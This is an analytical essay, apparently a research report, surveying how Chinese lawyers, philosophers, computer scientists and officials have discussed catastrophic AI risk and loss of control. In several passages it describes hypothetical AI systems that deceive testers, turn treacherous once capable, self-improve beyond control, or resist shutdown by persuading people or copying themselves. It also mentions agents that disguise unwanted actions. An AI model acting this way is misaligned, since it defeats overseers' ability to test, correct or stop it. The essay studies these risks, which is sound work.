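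Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more sceptical of the fear itself. In *阐释的偏差* ("Distorted interpretation"), Xu blamed science-fiction films for giving the public needless hope and panic about AI, since real systems lacked the abilities shown in the films. The popularity of Asimov's laws in Zhu's sample suggests that science fiction influenced academics too. But the danger could be real even if the films are inaccurate, and systems have become much more capable since Xu wrote.

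Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was more concerned with prevention. In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk", 2020), he treated strong AI, the older Chinese term for AGI, as the major risk of the future. He doubted that existing methods could contain it, because ethical constraints might fail, companies might not regulate themselves, terrorists might exploit the technology, and innovators recognised no forbidden areas. He wanted academics to create a specialised field of AI risk research, which suggests that China barely had one in 2020.

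### Could a robot commit a crime?

Chinese lawyers had begun arguing about strong AI well before 2020. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal studies"), Liu Yanhong (2019) wrote that work on AI in criminal law had grown explosively since 2017, and thought the State Council's AI plan may have encouraged it. Zhu's search for "AI ethics" probably missed most of this work. The lawyers mainly asked whether a robot that acted outside its programming could be a criminal. Such a robot would be out of control in a sense close to the strong sense of *shikong*, but the lawyers were usually thinking of a single offence, not a catastrophe.

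Liu Xianquan of the East China University of Political Science and Law was a leading supporter of taking the question seriously. His *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in criminal responsibility in the age of AI", 2021), a Japanese translation of his work, divides the history of robots into three stages: ordinary robots, which cannot learn; weak AI, which can learn but has no will of its own; and strong AI, which would make decisions from its own consciousness and will. As robots advance through these stages, they take over more of the decisions from people. He reasons that because free will is the core of criminal responsibility, responsibility must move to whoever, or whatever, makes the decision.

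He applies the scheme even to cash machines, which he classes as ordinary robots that are 10 to 30 percent "human". In his view, a thief who uses someone else's card commits fraud, because the machine can recognise a card and a password and so can be deceived, while someone who exploits a mechanical fault commits theft. He says weak AI may be 50 to 70 percent "human", but does not explain how to measure this.

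He is more cautious about regulating existing AI than his interest in robot criminals might suggest. He wants the law mainly to encourage innovation, with supervision second. He believes current criminal law already covers people who use AI to research weapons of mass destruction. If a weak AI system causes unforeseeable harm, he would treat the event as an accident and hold neither its developer nor its user criminally liable, which leaves a gap in liability for unforeseeable disasters.

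Liu Yanhong, a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, considered most of this debate a waste of effort. She complained that scholars had relabelled old problems as AI, including theft from cash machines, which China had used since 1987. She saw a much-discussed "robot killing" at a Volkswagen plant in 2015 as an ordinary industrial accident involving an automated machine. She also dismissed lawyers' use of Sophia, a humanoid robot that had talked of destroying humanity and received Saudi citizenship in 2017, as a test for theories of legal personality, because she considered the robot a publicity stunt.

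Her strongest objection is to punishing robots. Supporters of robot liability proposed deleting a robot's data, changing its program or destroying it, but repair shops already do all of this without a criminal trial. Punishment is supposed to cause suffering and express blame, and a robot that feels less than an ant can experience neither. Making a robot pay damages would not help, because the money would come from insurance or funds that people provide.

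She also pointed out that if strong AI were more intelligent than people and free to act, it would have no reason to accept rules that today's lawyers had written for it, and might start thinking about how to legislate for humans. She meant this as a reason to stop speculating, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that criminal law is the wrong tool for controlling a superintelligence. On the danger itself, she said mainly that even scientists did not know when such AI would arrive, and asked whether lawyers should also prepare laws for aliens. Shi Guanbin (2018), in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* ("On copyright in works by intelligent robots"), had also compared strong AI to an alien species, but his point was that humanity's relations with it would lie beyond existing law.

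Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University went further in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗?* ("Is AI a qualified subject of criminal responsibility?"), denying that anyone could ever build AI with a human mind. He argued that AI performed well only in single fields, could not form a will because it could not be conscious, and could not feel the pleasure of crime or the pain of punishment. General-purpose models have since made his point about single fields outdated. His points about consciousness and feeling still matter for blame, but a system can cause great harm without either.

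Newer AI changed the dispute but did not end it. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The development of generative AI and the emergence of criminal responsibility", 2024) still classes ChatGPT as weak AI, but argues that lacking life or a human brain does not by itself prevent a system from being responsible. Liu Xianquan (2025) kept his stages and applied them to privacy in *The Criminal Law Protection of Citizens' Privacy Rights in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. Wu Yisen (2025) proposed a compromise in *The Behavioral Subject Theory Approach to Liability Attribution for AI-Related Crimes*. Wu would let the law treat some autonomous AI as an actor in a crime, without making it criminally responsible, so that courts could analyse the roles of the people involved.

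In *Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Zhou Guangquan of Tsinghua University returns to human liability. He argues that negligence now depends on whether designers and manufacturers can control a risk and have planned reasonable ways to eliminate it in advance. Awareness of a less definite danger can be enough, even if they did not foresee the particular accident. This standard would cover some of the unexpected events that Liu Xianquan treated as accidents. Zhou still wants to limit punishment and leave room for innovation. His proposal is the most useful of the lawyers' proposals for preventing a catastrophe, because the designer's duty begins before any harm occurs.

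### Superintelligence since ChatGPT

By 2024 some social scientists were using the language of catastrophic risk. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, traced such risks to general or superhuman AI and said they could end in human extinction, though they thought such AI still faced obstacles. But they also put existing problems with algorithms and employment under the same heading. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), used Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI disaster and called for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, so the article is weak evidence of the Party's thinking.

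In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan, separates three ideas that other authors often merge: the "existential problem" of philosophers, the "ontological risk" of social scientists and the "catastrophic risk" of natural scientists. He then assesses four scientific responses to catastrophic risk.

- "Scientist AI", a proposal by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. Yang reports that many consider it too idealistic.
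- Superalignment means making AI far more capable than people follow human values. Yang finds its logic solid but sees a paradox in asking the weak to defeat the strong.
- Developers could feed models synthetic data until their performance collapses, which would slow progress towards superintelligence. This remains controversial.
- Distillation, normally a way to train one model on another's outputs, could serve to weaken a superintelligence.

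Yang also discusses a "Gödel bomb", apparently the self-destruct device that Zhao had imagined, and notes that its proposer has abandoned it. His alternative draws on Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves. A superintelligence ordered to shut down would put this principle above everything else and switch itself off, without trying to talk people out of the order or copying itself to survive. This clearly describes how a safe system should behave, but Yang still faces the difficulty he found in superalignment, since someone must get a more capable system to adopt the principle and keep to it.

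The following year, Yang and colleagues published a longer study, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), which contrasts "empirical" risks, such as misinformation and misuse, with "ontological" ones that change how people exist. They argue that officials cannot manage ontological risks by sorting AI systems into levels of risk, as the European Union does, because the danger comes from a continuing relationship between people and machines. Their main example is Jonathan Gavalas, an American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and later killed himself, and whose father then sued Google. The case is grave, but it concerns one person's death and an existing system, so "ontological risk" is a poor substitute for "catastrophic risk", even though Yang connects both with superintelligence.

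In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, Yang (2026) defends superintelligence as a subject against scholars who see it as a new slogan or a form of entertainment. He accepts that media stories about it can do harm, but thinks his critics overlook how deeply it could change human existence. A related complaint appears in *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China", 2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, whose author warns that "risk anxiety" could distort China's planned AI law. The author objects to treating bias, unemployment and long-term loss of control as if they would all arrive together, and wants rules to match what systems can do at each stage.

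Dong Ting's essay *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) appeared in *China Daily* and on the website of Tsinghua's security studies centre. Dong asks why countries that agree AI may threaten human survival go straight back to competing, and answers that defining AI risk has itself become an area of competition. In Dong's account, when Americans emphasise existential risk from frontier models, they make their own companies look indispensable to controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics, where they have regulatory expertise, and China challenges Western dominance by calling AI safety a "global public good". Companies and academic disciplines likewise favour the risks they are best placed to address.

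Dong calls for solid technical research and emergency mechanisms whatever definition prevails, and does not conclude that the dangers are imaginary. But Dong considers a single global framework unachievable and unnecessary, and would let different systems of governance compete and learn from each other. That could work well for privacy or bias, where a country can correct a failed policy. It is much less suitable for a catastrophe that spreads across borders, because one country's failure could harm all the others before anyone could learn from it. Dong also overstates how far interests determine the answers. Governments may disagree about which risk matters most, but researchers in any country can test whether a model helps a user make a pathogen or resists being switched off.

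## Which Chinese scientists argued that AI could be catastrophic, and who disagreed?

Computer scientists, who hardly appear in Zhu's sample, have given some of China's most serious warnings about AI. In 2021, Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun of Peking University helped write one of the first detailed warnings. Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen have also warned of catastrophe, though from somewhat different dangers. Their critics, who have seldom called the danger imaginary, have more often said that such dangerous AI is far off, that the faults of existing AI deserve more attention, or that today's most popular technology will not lead to it.

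### The 2021 paper on AGI

Liu Yuqing and six colleagues argued in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) that humanity could face grave dangers once AGI arrives. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a consulting project on AI strategy, so the paper was probably meant for policymakers as well as engineers.

They define AGI as a system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a separate system for each. They expect AGI to be conscious and to have its own values. It would obey people at first but gradually make more decisions for itself, and nobody knows whether it would respect people's lives and property.

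The authors see three sources of danger: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a conscious system that people cannot control. Someone using an uninterpretable medical system, for example, can judge its diagnoses only statistically and cannot check whether something has interfered with its objective. As examples of unreliability, the authors mention a European rocket that failed because its data had more digits than the hardware could handle, and a "flash crash" on Wall Street. These were ordinary engineering failures. The argument for catastrophe depends mostly on the third source, and goes roughly like this:

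1. People design the first AGI and can control it well.
2. The AGI works out its own rules for developing further, possibly far more efficiently than people could.
3. Each improvement speeds up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Past a critical point, computers can design intelligence by themselves and replace people in AI research.
4. The system comes to surpass people in every ability, and may then stop obeying them.
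5. Early tests cannot rule this out, because a capable AGI can adapt its strategy to its situation. Good behaviour in the laboratory says little about what it will do later.
6. If such an "intelligence explosion" happens, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

"Default" here means what happens if nobody takes precautions. The paper calls for humanity to design a "controlled intelligence explosion" with the right starting conditions, not for an end to AGI research.

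The conclusion is stronger than these steps justify. A machine that stops obeying people might do little harm unless it also has a reason to act against them. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Liu and colleagues cite repeatedly, argued that a system with almost any goal would have such a reason, because it will do better if it gathers resources and stops people from switching it off. The paper leaves this step out and emphasises consciousness, which Bostrom's argument does not need.

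Much of the rest comes from Bostrom. He coined the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that behaved well while it was weak turns on people. The paper also follows him in listing four ways to choose an AI's motives. Designers could specify its rules or goals directly, limit its ambitions, start with an agent whose motives are acceptable and make it more capable, or give it a procedure for working out the right standards itself. The example of an AI that is told to make people smile, and does so by stimulating their muscles, also resembles one of his. The critical point in step 3 builds on an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which computer ability is a rising sea that slowly covers a landscape of human skills. The paper takes this image from *Life 3.0*, a popular book by the physicist Max Tegmark.

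The paper's own contributions are mostly about engineering. It connects AGI with "neurocomputers", hardware modelled on the brain, which Huang had studied for years. It proposes giving an AGI one network for values and another for actions. Because nobody can reliably constrain the reasoning inside the value network, engineers would add explicit rules to the action network and check each action against them. "Trusted computing", a defence against malicious code, would monitor the system's behaviour over time and interrupt it if it departed from the intended values. The paper also calls for common standards for model design, training methods, datasets and safeguards, along with international cooperation and more Chinese specialists in AGI.

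They acknowledge that some of these measures have limits, since no set of rules can cover every situation and an AI's motives might change as its abilities grow. They also suggest that emulating a whole brain may be the only way to reproduce human values in a machine. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper confused in places. For instance, they call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values, then say almost immediately that imitating the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult. They also recommend building AGI that learns how to learn, but conclude that it should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. The paper is therefore more useful as evidence of what worried them than as a guide to preventing it.

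Sheehan considered the paper notable because of Gao's influence and did not find its arguments especially new. Gao directed a major AI laboratory, was a dean at Peking University and sat on several high-level science advisory bodies. When Sheehan wrote in 2024, Gao was also the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University led another in April 2025. Gao's name on the paper made its arguments harder to dismiss as science fiction. His Politburo lecture came three years before the paper, so it does not show that he pressed those arguments on the leadership.

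### What other scientists fear

Sheehan describes Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University as perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Yao worked at leading American universities for thirty years before returning in 2004, and graduates of his highly selective programme at Tsinghua have founded leading AI start-ups. He began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020 and spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023.

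That October, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published the following May (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They note that companies are trying to build general systems that act and pursue goals on their own. As such systems become more capable and independent, they warn, people could irreversibly lose control of them, and the result could include large-scale loss of life and even human extinction. Unlike the argument of Liu and colleagues, theirs does not depend on the machine being conscious. They call on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

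Yao has since put more emphasis on deception. In July 2025, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Shanghai, he signed a statement warning that advanced systems may deceive people and escape their control. Deception gives step 5 of the 2021 argument a more definite mechanism, because passing a test proves little if a model can recognise the test and hide what it would otherwise do.

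Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He has also linked the danger to AI's spread from handling information to operating machines and working with living things, where a loss of control could do more harm. Xue, a public policy scholar, focuses more on institutions than on the technology itself. His committee's principle of "agile governance" reflects a concern that the technology will change faster than the rules. Joint texts are weaker evidence of Xue's and Zhang's individual views than their own lectures would be, because a signatory can accept a general warning without agreeing with all the reasoning behind it.

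Zeng Yi told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He said that people have no protection in the near term against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that they have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them in the long term. His fear is related to his hope for "symbiosis" between people and machines, because if a superintelligence cannot be kept under control for ever, people's safety will depend on whether it has some reason to care about them. Zeng has not shown how anyone could provide that reason.

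Zhou Bowen came to the subject later, at least in public. He worked at IBM in the United States for more than ten years and ran AI research at JD.com before he became director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In his first public appearance as director, at the World AI Conference in July 2024, he called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. His main fear is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to make it safe.

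Zhou's remedy, which he calls the "AI-45° Law", is that capability and safety should rise together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. The law is a memorable description of the imbalance but a poor measure of it, because capability and safety have no common unit and the angle depends on how someone scales the axes. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before Zhou's speech.

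Zhou and his colleagues also proposed a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" with three levels. At the lowest level, training gives a model roughly acceptable behaviour. At the middle level, people can intervene in the system to correct it. At the highest, the system reflects on its own actions and on what people value. Some of the techniques, such as interpreting a model's internal workings, are still research goals, so the ladder is more a list of promising fields than a plan for safe AGI. More recently, Zhou has said developers should "make safe AI" from the start instead of trying to "make AI safe" afterwards. But the laboratory's main example, a model called SafeWork-R1, seems to be trained much like other leading models.

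According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he has since become chair of a new working group on AI safety standards, and on 31 March 2026 he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

Zheng Nanning is less well known abroad. Three months after briefing the Politburo, he warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control in the strong sense, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference. Liu and colleagues had described a similar route four years earlier.

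### Distant, already here, or on another path

Gao told the 2024 conference that AGI was a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou were calling for urgent action. His view may be consistent with the 2021 paper, in which he and his co-authors warned about what AGI could do if it arrived but never claimed that it was close. They thought that scientists might analyse brains in enough detail to design new kinds of neural network within twenty years. Someone can believe that AGI would be catastrophic without precautions and also that there is plenty of time to take them. Gao's timeline still matters for policy, because a distant danger justifies research more easily than immediate limits on companies.

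The 2021 paper also records an earlier dispute over whether scientists should pursue AGI. In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that mainstream researchers did not regard AGI as a goal, and he advised against actively working on it. Huang, who later helped write the warning about catastrophe, replied in the next issue that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that the evolution of intelligence would not stop.

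Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, also wrote in 2018 that true AI was still very far off. But according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he considered the faults of existing systems an immediate worry, above all bias and deepfakes. At a 2022 conference in Wuzhen, he said that scientists had once expected to lose control of robots only when machines became about as intelligent as people, but that they had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

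Zhang Bo used "lose control" to mean that neural networks behave in ways their designers cannot fully predict or explain, not that machines were resisting human commands. In the same period, he dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to make weapons, but said that deepfake fraud was already a serious problem. He wanted laws and public pressure to deter deliberate misuse. To prevent accidents, he recommended thorough testing, supervision throughout development and use, and remedies prepared in advance. He proposed these measures for more ordinary risks, but most of them would also help against extreme ones.

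Zhang has spoken more gravely about AI that surpasses people. He warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI developed "subjective consciousness", and said people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, so such machines should be restricted. He also believes intelligence and control conflict, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that a "third generation" of AI, combining knowledge and rules with learning from data, will be both more capable and more controllable. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to emphasise faults in existing systems.

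Other scientists doubt that large language models will lead to AGI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* reports that they mainly question whether finding regularities in huge amounts of text can produce general intelligence. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025) reports an interview with Zhu, a well-known sceptic, who thinks China should not simply copy the American focus on models that need vast data and computing power. He wants it to explore several routes to AGI at once, including models of human cognition and systems that learn from "small data". He also sees the AGI race partly as a contest over who controls the narrative.

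Song-Chun Zhu criticizes the usual route to AGI and the stories Americans tell about it. His criticism gives little reason to think AGI itself would be safe, and he wants China to build it. Even if another method produced AGI, people would still have to control a system as capable as themselves. The progress of large models has also weakened the argument that their approach would soon reach its limits.

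Huang's views have changed the most visibly. In 2015 he argued that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain", and hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity. He admitted he might be too optimistic and that people might meet either angels or devils. The 2021 paper was much more pessimistic. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling on AI developers to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4.

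By mid-2025 he preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing AI progress. Asked whether advances in capability and safety conflicted, he said that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields. He did not withdraw his support for the earlier pause, even though a pause would slow progress. He has also said that people should put as much effort into the risks as into development, but doubts that they will. The Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. In 2024 he still expected AGI in about 2045, as he had in 2015.

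### A survey on strong AI

Zeng also surveyed other people in China. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses collected between 18 May and 14 July 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. AI academics and developers made up 29 percent of the sample, people working in other natural sciences 27 percent, and scholars in the humanities and social sciences 5 percent. The rest had other occupations. The respondents included 63 experts with honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations. Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

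| View | All respondents | Honoured experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.4% | 72.1% |
| People should develop strong AI | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | about 69% | 69.4% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with it | about 69% | 75.8% |

If everyone answered both of the first two questions, at least 45 percent of respondents believed both that strong AI threatened human existence and that people should develop it. When Zeng and Sun asked about risks in an open question, respondents most often mentioned AI that nobody could control. Many also mentioned unemployment and inequality. The benefit respondents mentioned most often was higher productivity.

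People who worked in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences, a group of only about 55, were the least keen on developing strong AI, though 64 percent still favoured it. The honoured experts were slightly more worried than the full sample, but there were so few of them that the gap of four percentage points means little.

The survey did not measure how likely respondents thought a disaster was. Someone who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and someone who thought it nearly certain could both have answered yes. The sample was also far from random. Anyone could fill in the questionnaire, and the researchers shared it with their contacts on WeChat, China's main messaging app, so it probably attracted people already interested in the subject.

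The date respondents chose most often for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun count everyone who chose any date, about 89 percent, and conclude that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did. But "after 2120" has no upper limit, so it cannot be compared with a foreign forecast for a particular year. Only about three of the honoured experts thought that autonomous AI could match humans by 2030.

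Zeng and Sun concluded that most respondents would not want the development of strong AI to stop, and that research on its dangers should begin before it exists. The survey supports the first conclusion for this sample in 2021, but it cannot show what Chinese people think now, after several years of using much more capable AI.

### The growth of frontier-safety research

Published research is another measure of concern, since studying a danger takes more effort than signing a statement. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the consultancy Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month over the previous six months and identified 11 groups that had written a substantial share of them. The research covered how to make models forget dangerous knowledge, how people might misuse AI in biology and chemistry, and whether language models seek power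 or show signs of self-awareness.

Concordia AI published its latest edition in July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives its main figures as about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, almost four times the monthly average from early 2024. The number of key research groups had risen to 28, including 20 at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had helped to write about one paper in ten. Research topics have also changed with the technology. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes recent research on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that disguise actions their users would not want.

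The growth is real, but the comparison is rough because it sets a single month, which can be unusually busy, against a six-month average for 2024. AI research as a whole has grown too, and these counts do not show whether safety takes up a larger share of it. A paper on a minor defence also counts the same as one that changes how companies train their models.

A lack of funding may limit who can do AI safety research in China. Nick Corvino, a writer quoted by EconoTimes, says independent safety researchers there have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but nobody has published the share that went to AI safety. Foreign charities must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. As a result, universities and state-backed laboratories do most of the research, and researchers outside them have little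 chance to set a different agenda.

### How typical are the prominent voices?

The best-known warnings come from a small group of scientists. Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Bo all work at Tsinghua, Gao and Huang at Peking University, and most of the others at state-backed institutes. The Carnegie Endowment also traces Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk to a small group whose members had unusual standing with officials. Several of them have signed the same international statements, so counting signatures would exaggerate how many people reached these views independently.

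Liu and colleagues did not think they spoke for their profession. They wrote in 2021 that Chinese academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to AGI *anquan*, and that China lagged behind the international frontier in studying its risks. The survey suggests that many people already shared their basic fear at the time, though that doesn't mean they were working on the problem.

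CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) and on reducing harm. They run a network for safety researchers in China, and company employees have told them that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities. The estimate is informal, and CMLKevin and Sun are seeking donations to expand their work, which may encourage them to stress the shortage.

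Younger engineers may fear different things. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely in China. Zhang translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu expected AI to match his specialised programming skill within a year, and worried that a few technology companies would control the most advanced systems while everyone else made do with weaker ones. He kept working because he expected other companies to build the same technology if he stopped. Liu was more afraid of the people who would control AI than of machines escaping human control, the danger Yao and Zeng have warned about. He concluded that the best AI should be open and cheap for everyone. That would spread its power more widely but could also make dangerous systems harder to contain.

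## How did loss of control enter the language of China's leaders?

Between 2023 and 2026, China's leaders moved from promising "controllable" AI to warning that people could lose control of it. China's ambassador to the United Nations gave an early version of the warning in July 2023. Xi Jinping used the word *shikong* ("loss of control") about new technologies in general in January 2026, and about AI specifically that July.

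| Date | Speaker or body | Phrase | Risk probably meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, UN Security Council | "runaway wild horse" | AI that nobody can stop, including autonomous weapons |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | AI "always remains under human control" | None named |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum | oversight to "ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Disputed; mainly sudden dangers to the public |
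| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, Davos | "gray rhino" | Reckless competition between countries |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | AI risks in general |
| January 2026 | Xi, speaking to the Politburo | *jishu shikong*, "technology out of control" | New technologies, including AI |
| June 2026 | Premier Li Qiang, Dalian | "losing control and ethical lapses" | New technologies, chiefly AI |
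| July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference | "forestall loss of control" | AI, in a sense Xi left open |

### Early statements to foreign audiences

Zhang told the Security Council that countries should prevent machines from killing autonomously and make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". The meeting was about peace and security, which may be why he mentioned autonomous killing. He did not go as far as Zeng Yi, who warned of human extinction at the same meeting, but a machine that nobody can stop is close to the strong sense of *shikong*. Zhang's words appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The group was looking for signs that China would cooperate, so its memo is better evidence of how strongly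 Chinese officials have spoken than of how often.

Three months later, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included the demand for permanent human control, in nearly the same words as the 2021 norms. The Initiative is a short set of principles for governments, so the demand there is unlikely to be mainly about a consumer's right to opt out, which was prominent in the norms. Sheehan sees the Initiative as the moment when the top leadership endorsed the principle. The Chinese government also proposed using AI to prevent AI risks, and supported talks at the UN on a new international body to govern AI. A few weeks later it signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI.

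A warning about losing control of AI is stronger than a demand for human control. Officials can repeat the demand for years without asking whether anything threatens that control, but once a leader names the risk, subordinates have a reason to ask how likely it is and which ministry should deal with it.

### Reading the Third Plenum clause

The AI clause in the Third Plenum's July 2024 resolution contains no reference to control or to any particular danger, so readers have had to infer one from the clause's position in the text and from what Party writers published afterwards.

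The clause appears beside disaster relief and biosafety, which suggests, as Sheehan argued, that the drafters had a large-scale threat to the public in mind. For biosafety, they call for monitoring, early warning and risk prevention. Nine months later the Politburo called for nearly the same measures for AI, so officials may have been adapting methods they already used against epidemics. The parallel is not conclusive, because the State Council had already proposed an early-warning mechanism for AI in 2017.

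Two events in February 2025 strengthen this reading. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the government published a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing one from 2005, and listed AI *anquan* among the risks that officials must monitor. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on building a "safer China", Xi grouped AI with disasters, industrial accidents, unsafe food and drugs, and cybersecurity. He called for preventing such harms.

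The emergency plan also shows how broad the category is, since it lists AI beside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. All of these can start small and spread quickly, which is a good reason to watch for them, but a danger on the list is not necessarily catastrophic. A financial anomaly, for example, may not kill anyone.

The official explainer refers to employment and privacy, which suggests a different reading. If these were the main concern, that would explain why the drafters chose a term as broad as *anquan* and why Party members heard nothing about runaway machines, but it would be harder to explain why the clause was put under public security. Job losses from a new technology usually build up over years, and governments respond with training and benefits, not disaster relief. Privacy fits better under that heading, because the cybersecurity clause comes immediately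 before the one on AI.

Although the neighbouring cybersecurity clause would also fit a worry about hackers, a separate clause on AI would have been unnecessary if networks had been the only concern.

The *People's Daily* op-ed, whose author also wanted research on "frontier safety technology", makes most sense if the Party was worried about the models themselves. But an op-ed has less authority than an explainer issued with the resolution, and its author may have been promoting one of several interpretations.

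The clause most likely gave ministries a general mandate to prepare for sudden AI dangers and left them to decide which ones. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, read it in roughly this way. In a December 2024 essay summarised by Concordia AI, its researchers cited the resolution to argue that AI *anquan* would be a key area of work for five years. They discussed deepfakes, cyberattacks, social disruption and the danger of China developing AI too slowly. They also acknowledged that innovations could trigger catastrophes and recommended measures against CBRN misuse, but they did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

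### 2025: a rhino and an emergency system

Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders and head of its Central Science and Technology Commission, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. MIRI quotes him as saying that a "gray rhino", a highly probable threat that people neglect, will appear if "reckless competition among countries" continues. His warning was about the race between countries rather than dangerous machines. Concordia AI adds that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that when they have done so in finance, concrete government action has tended to accompany it.

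Ding argued that safety would help development, just as a car's brakes let a driver accelerate with confidence. He also promised that China would not take part in reckless competition. A race could lead to loss of control if developers skipped tests to get ahead, but his remarks also suited China's long-standing complaint about American export controls.

The government's annual work report in March, one of the year's most important documents, added references to large models and embodied AI (AI that acts through robots and other machines) but still did not address AI safety. In April the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. *AI Safety in China #20* identifies this session as the first time the Chinese government spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. The newsletter also describes the session's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response as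 one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level document up to then.

The official summary is more specific about the mechanisms than about the danger, and it mentions neither generative AI nor AGI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision and had rarely discussed large models in public, although he warned about recursive self-improvement three months later. An emergency system makes sense for harm that happens quickly, which would exclude some social problems. But it would be as useful after the failure of an AI system that ran a power grid as after the escape of a frontier model.

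### 2026: Xi names the danger

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi tells officials only to "guard against related risks". The Party's theory journal published the full speech on 1 June (Qiushi, 2026). In the Chinese text, Xi tells officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as loss of control over technology (*jishu shikong*, 技术失控), ethical failures and the misuse of data.

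*Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026) covers more than AI. It lists quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and 6G networks as the main fields to develop, so "technology out of control" could refer to an engineered microbe as easily as to an AI system.

The delay in publication makes the phrase hard to date. Xi may well have said *shikong* in January, since official summaries omit a great deal. But Party editors could also have revised the speech before printing it, and in the meantime Anthropic had revealed the hacking ability of its model Mythos.

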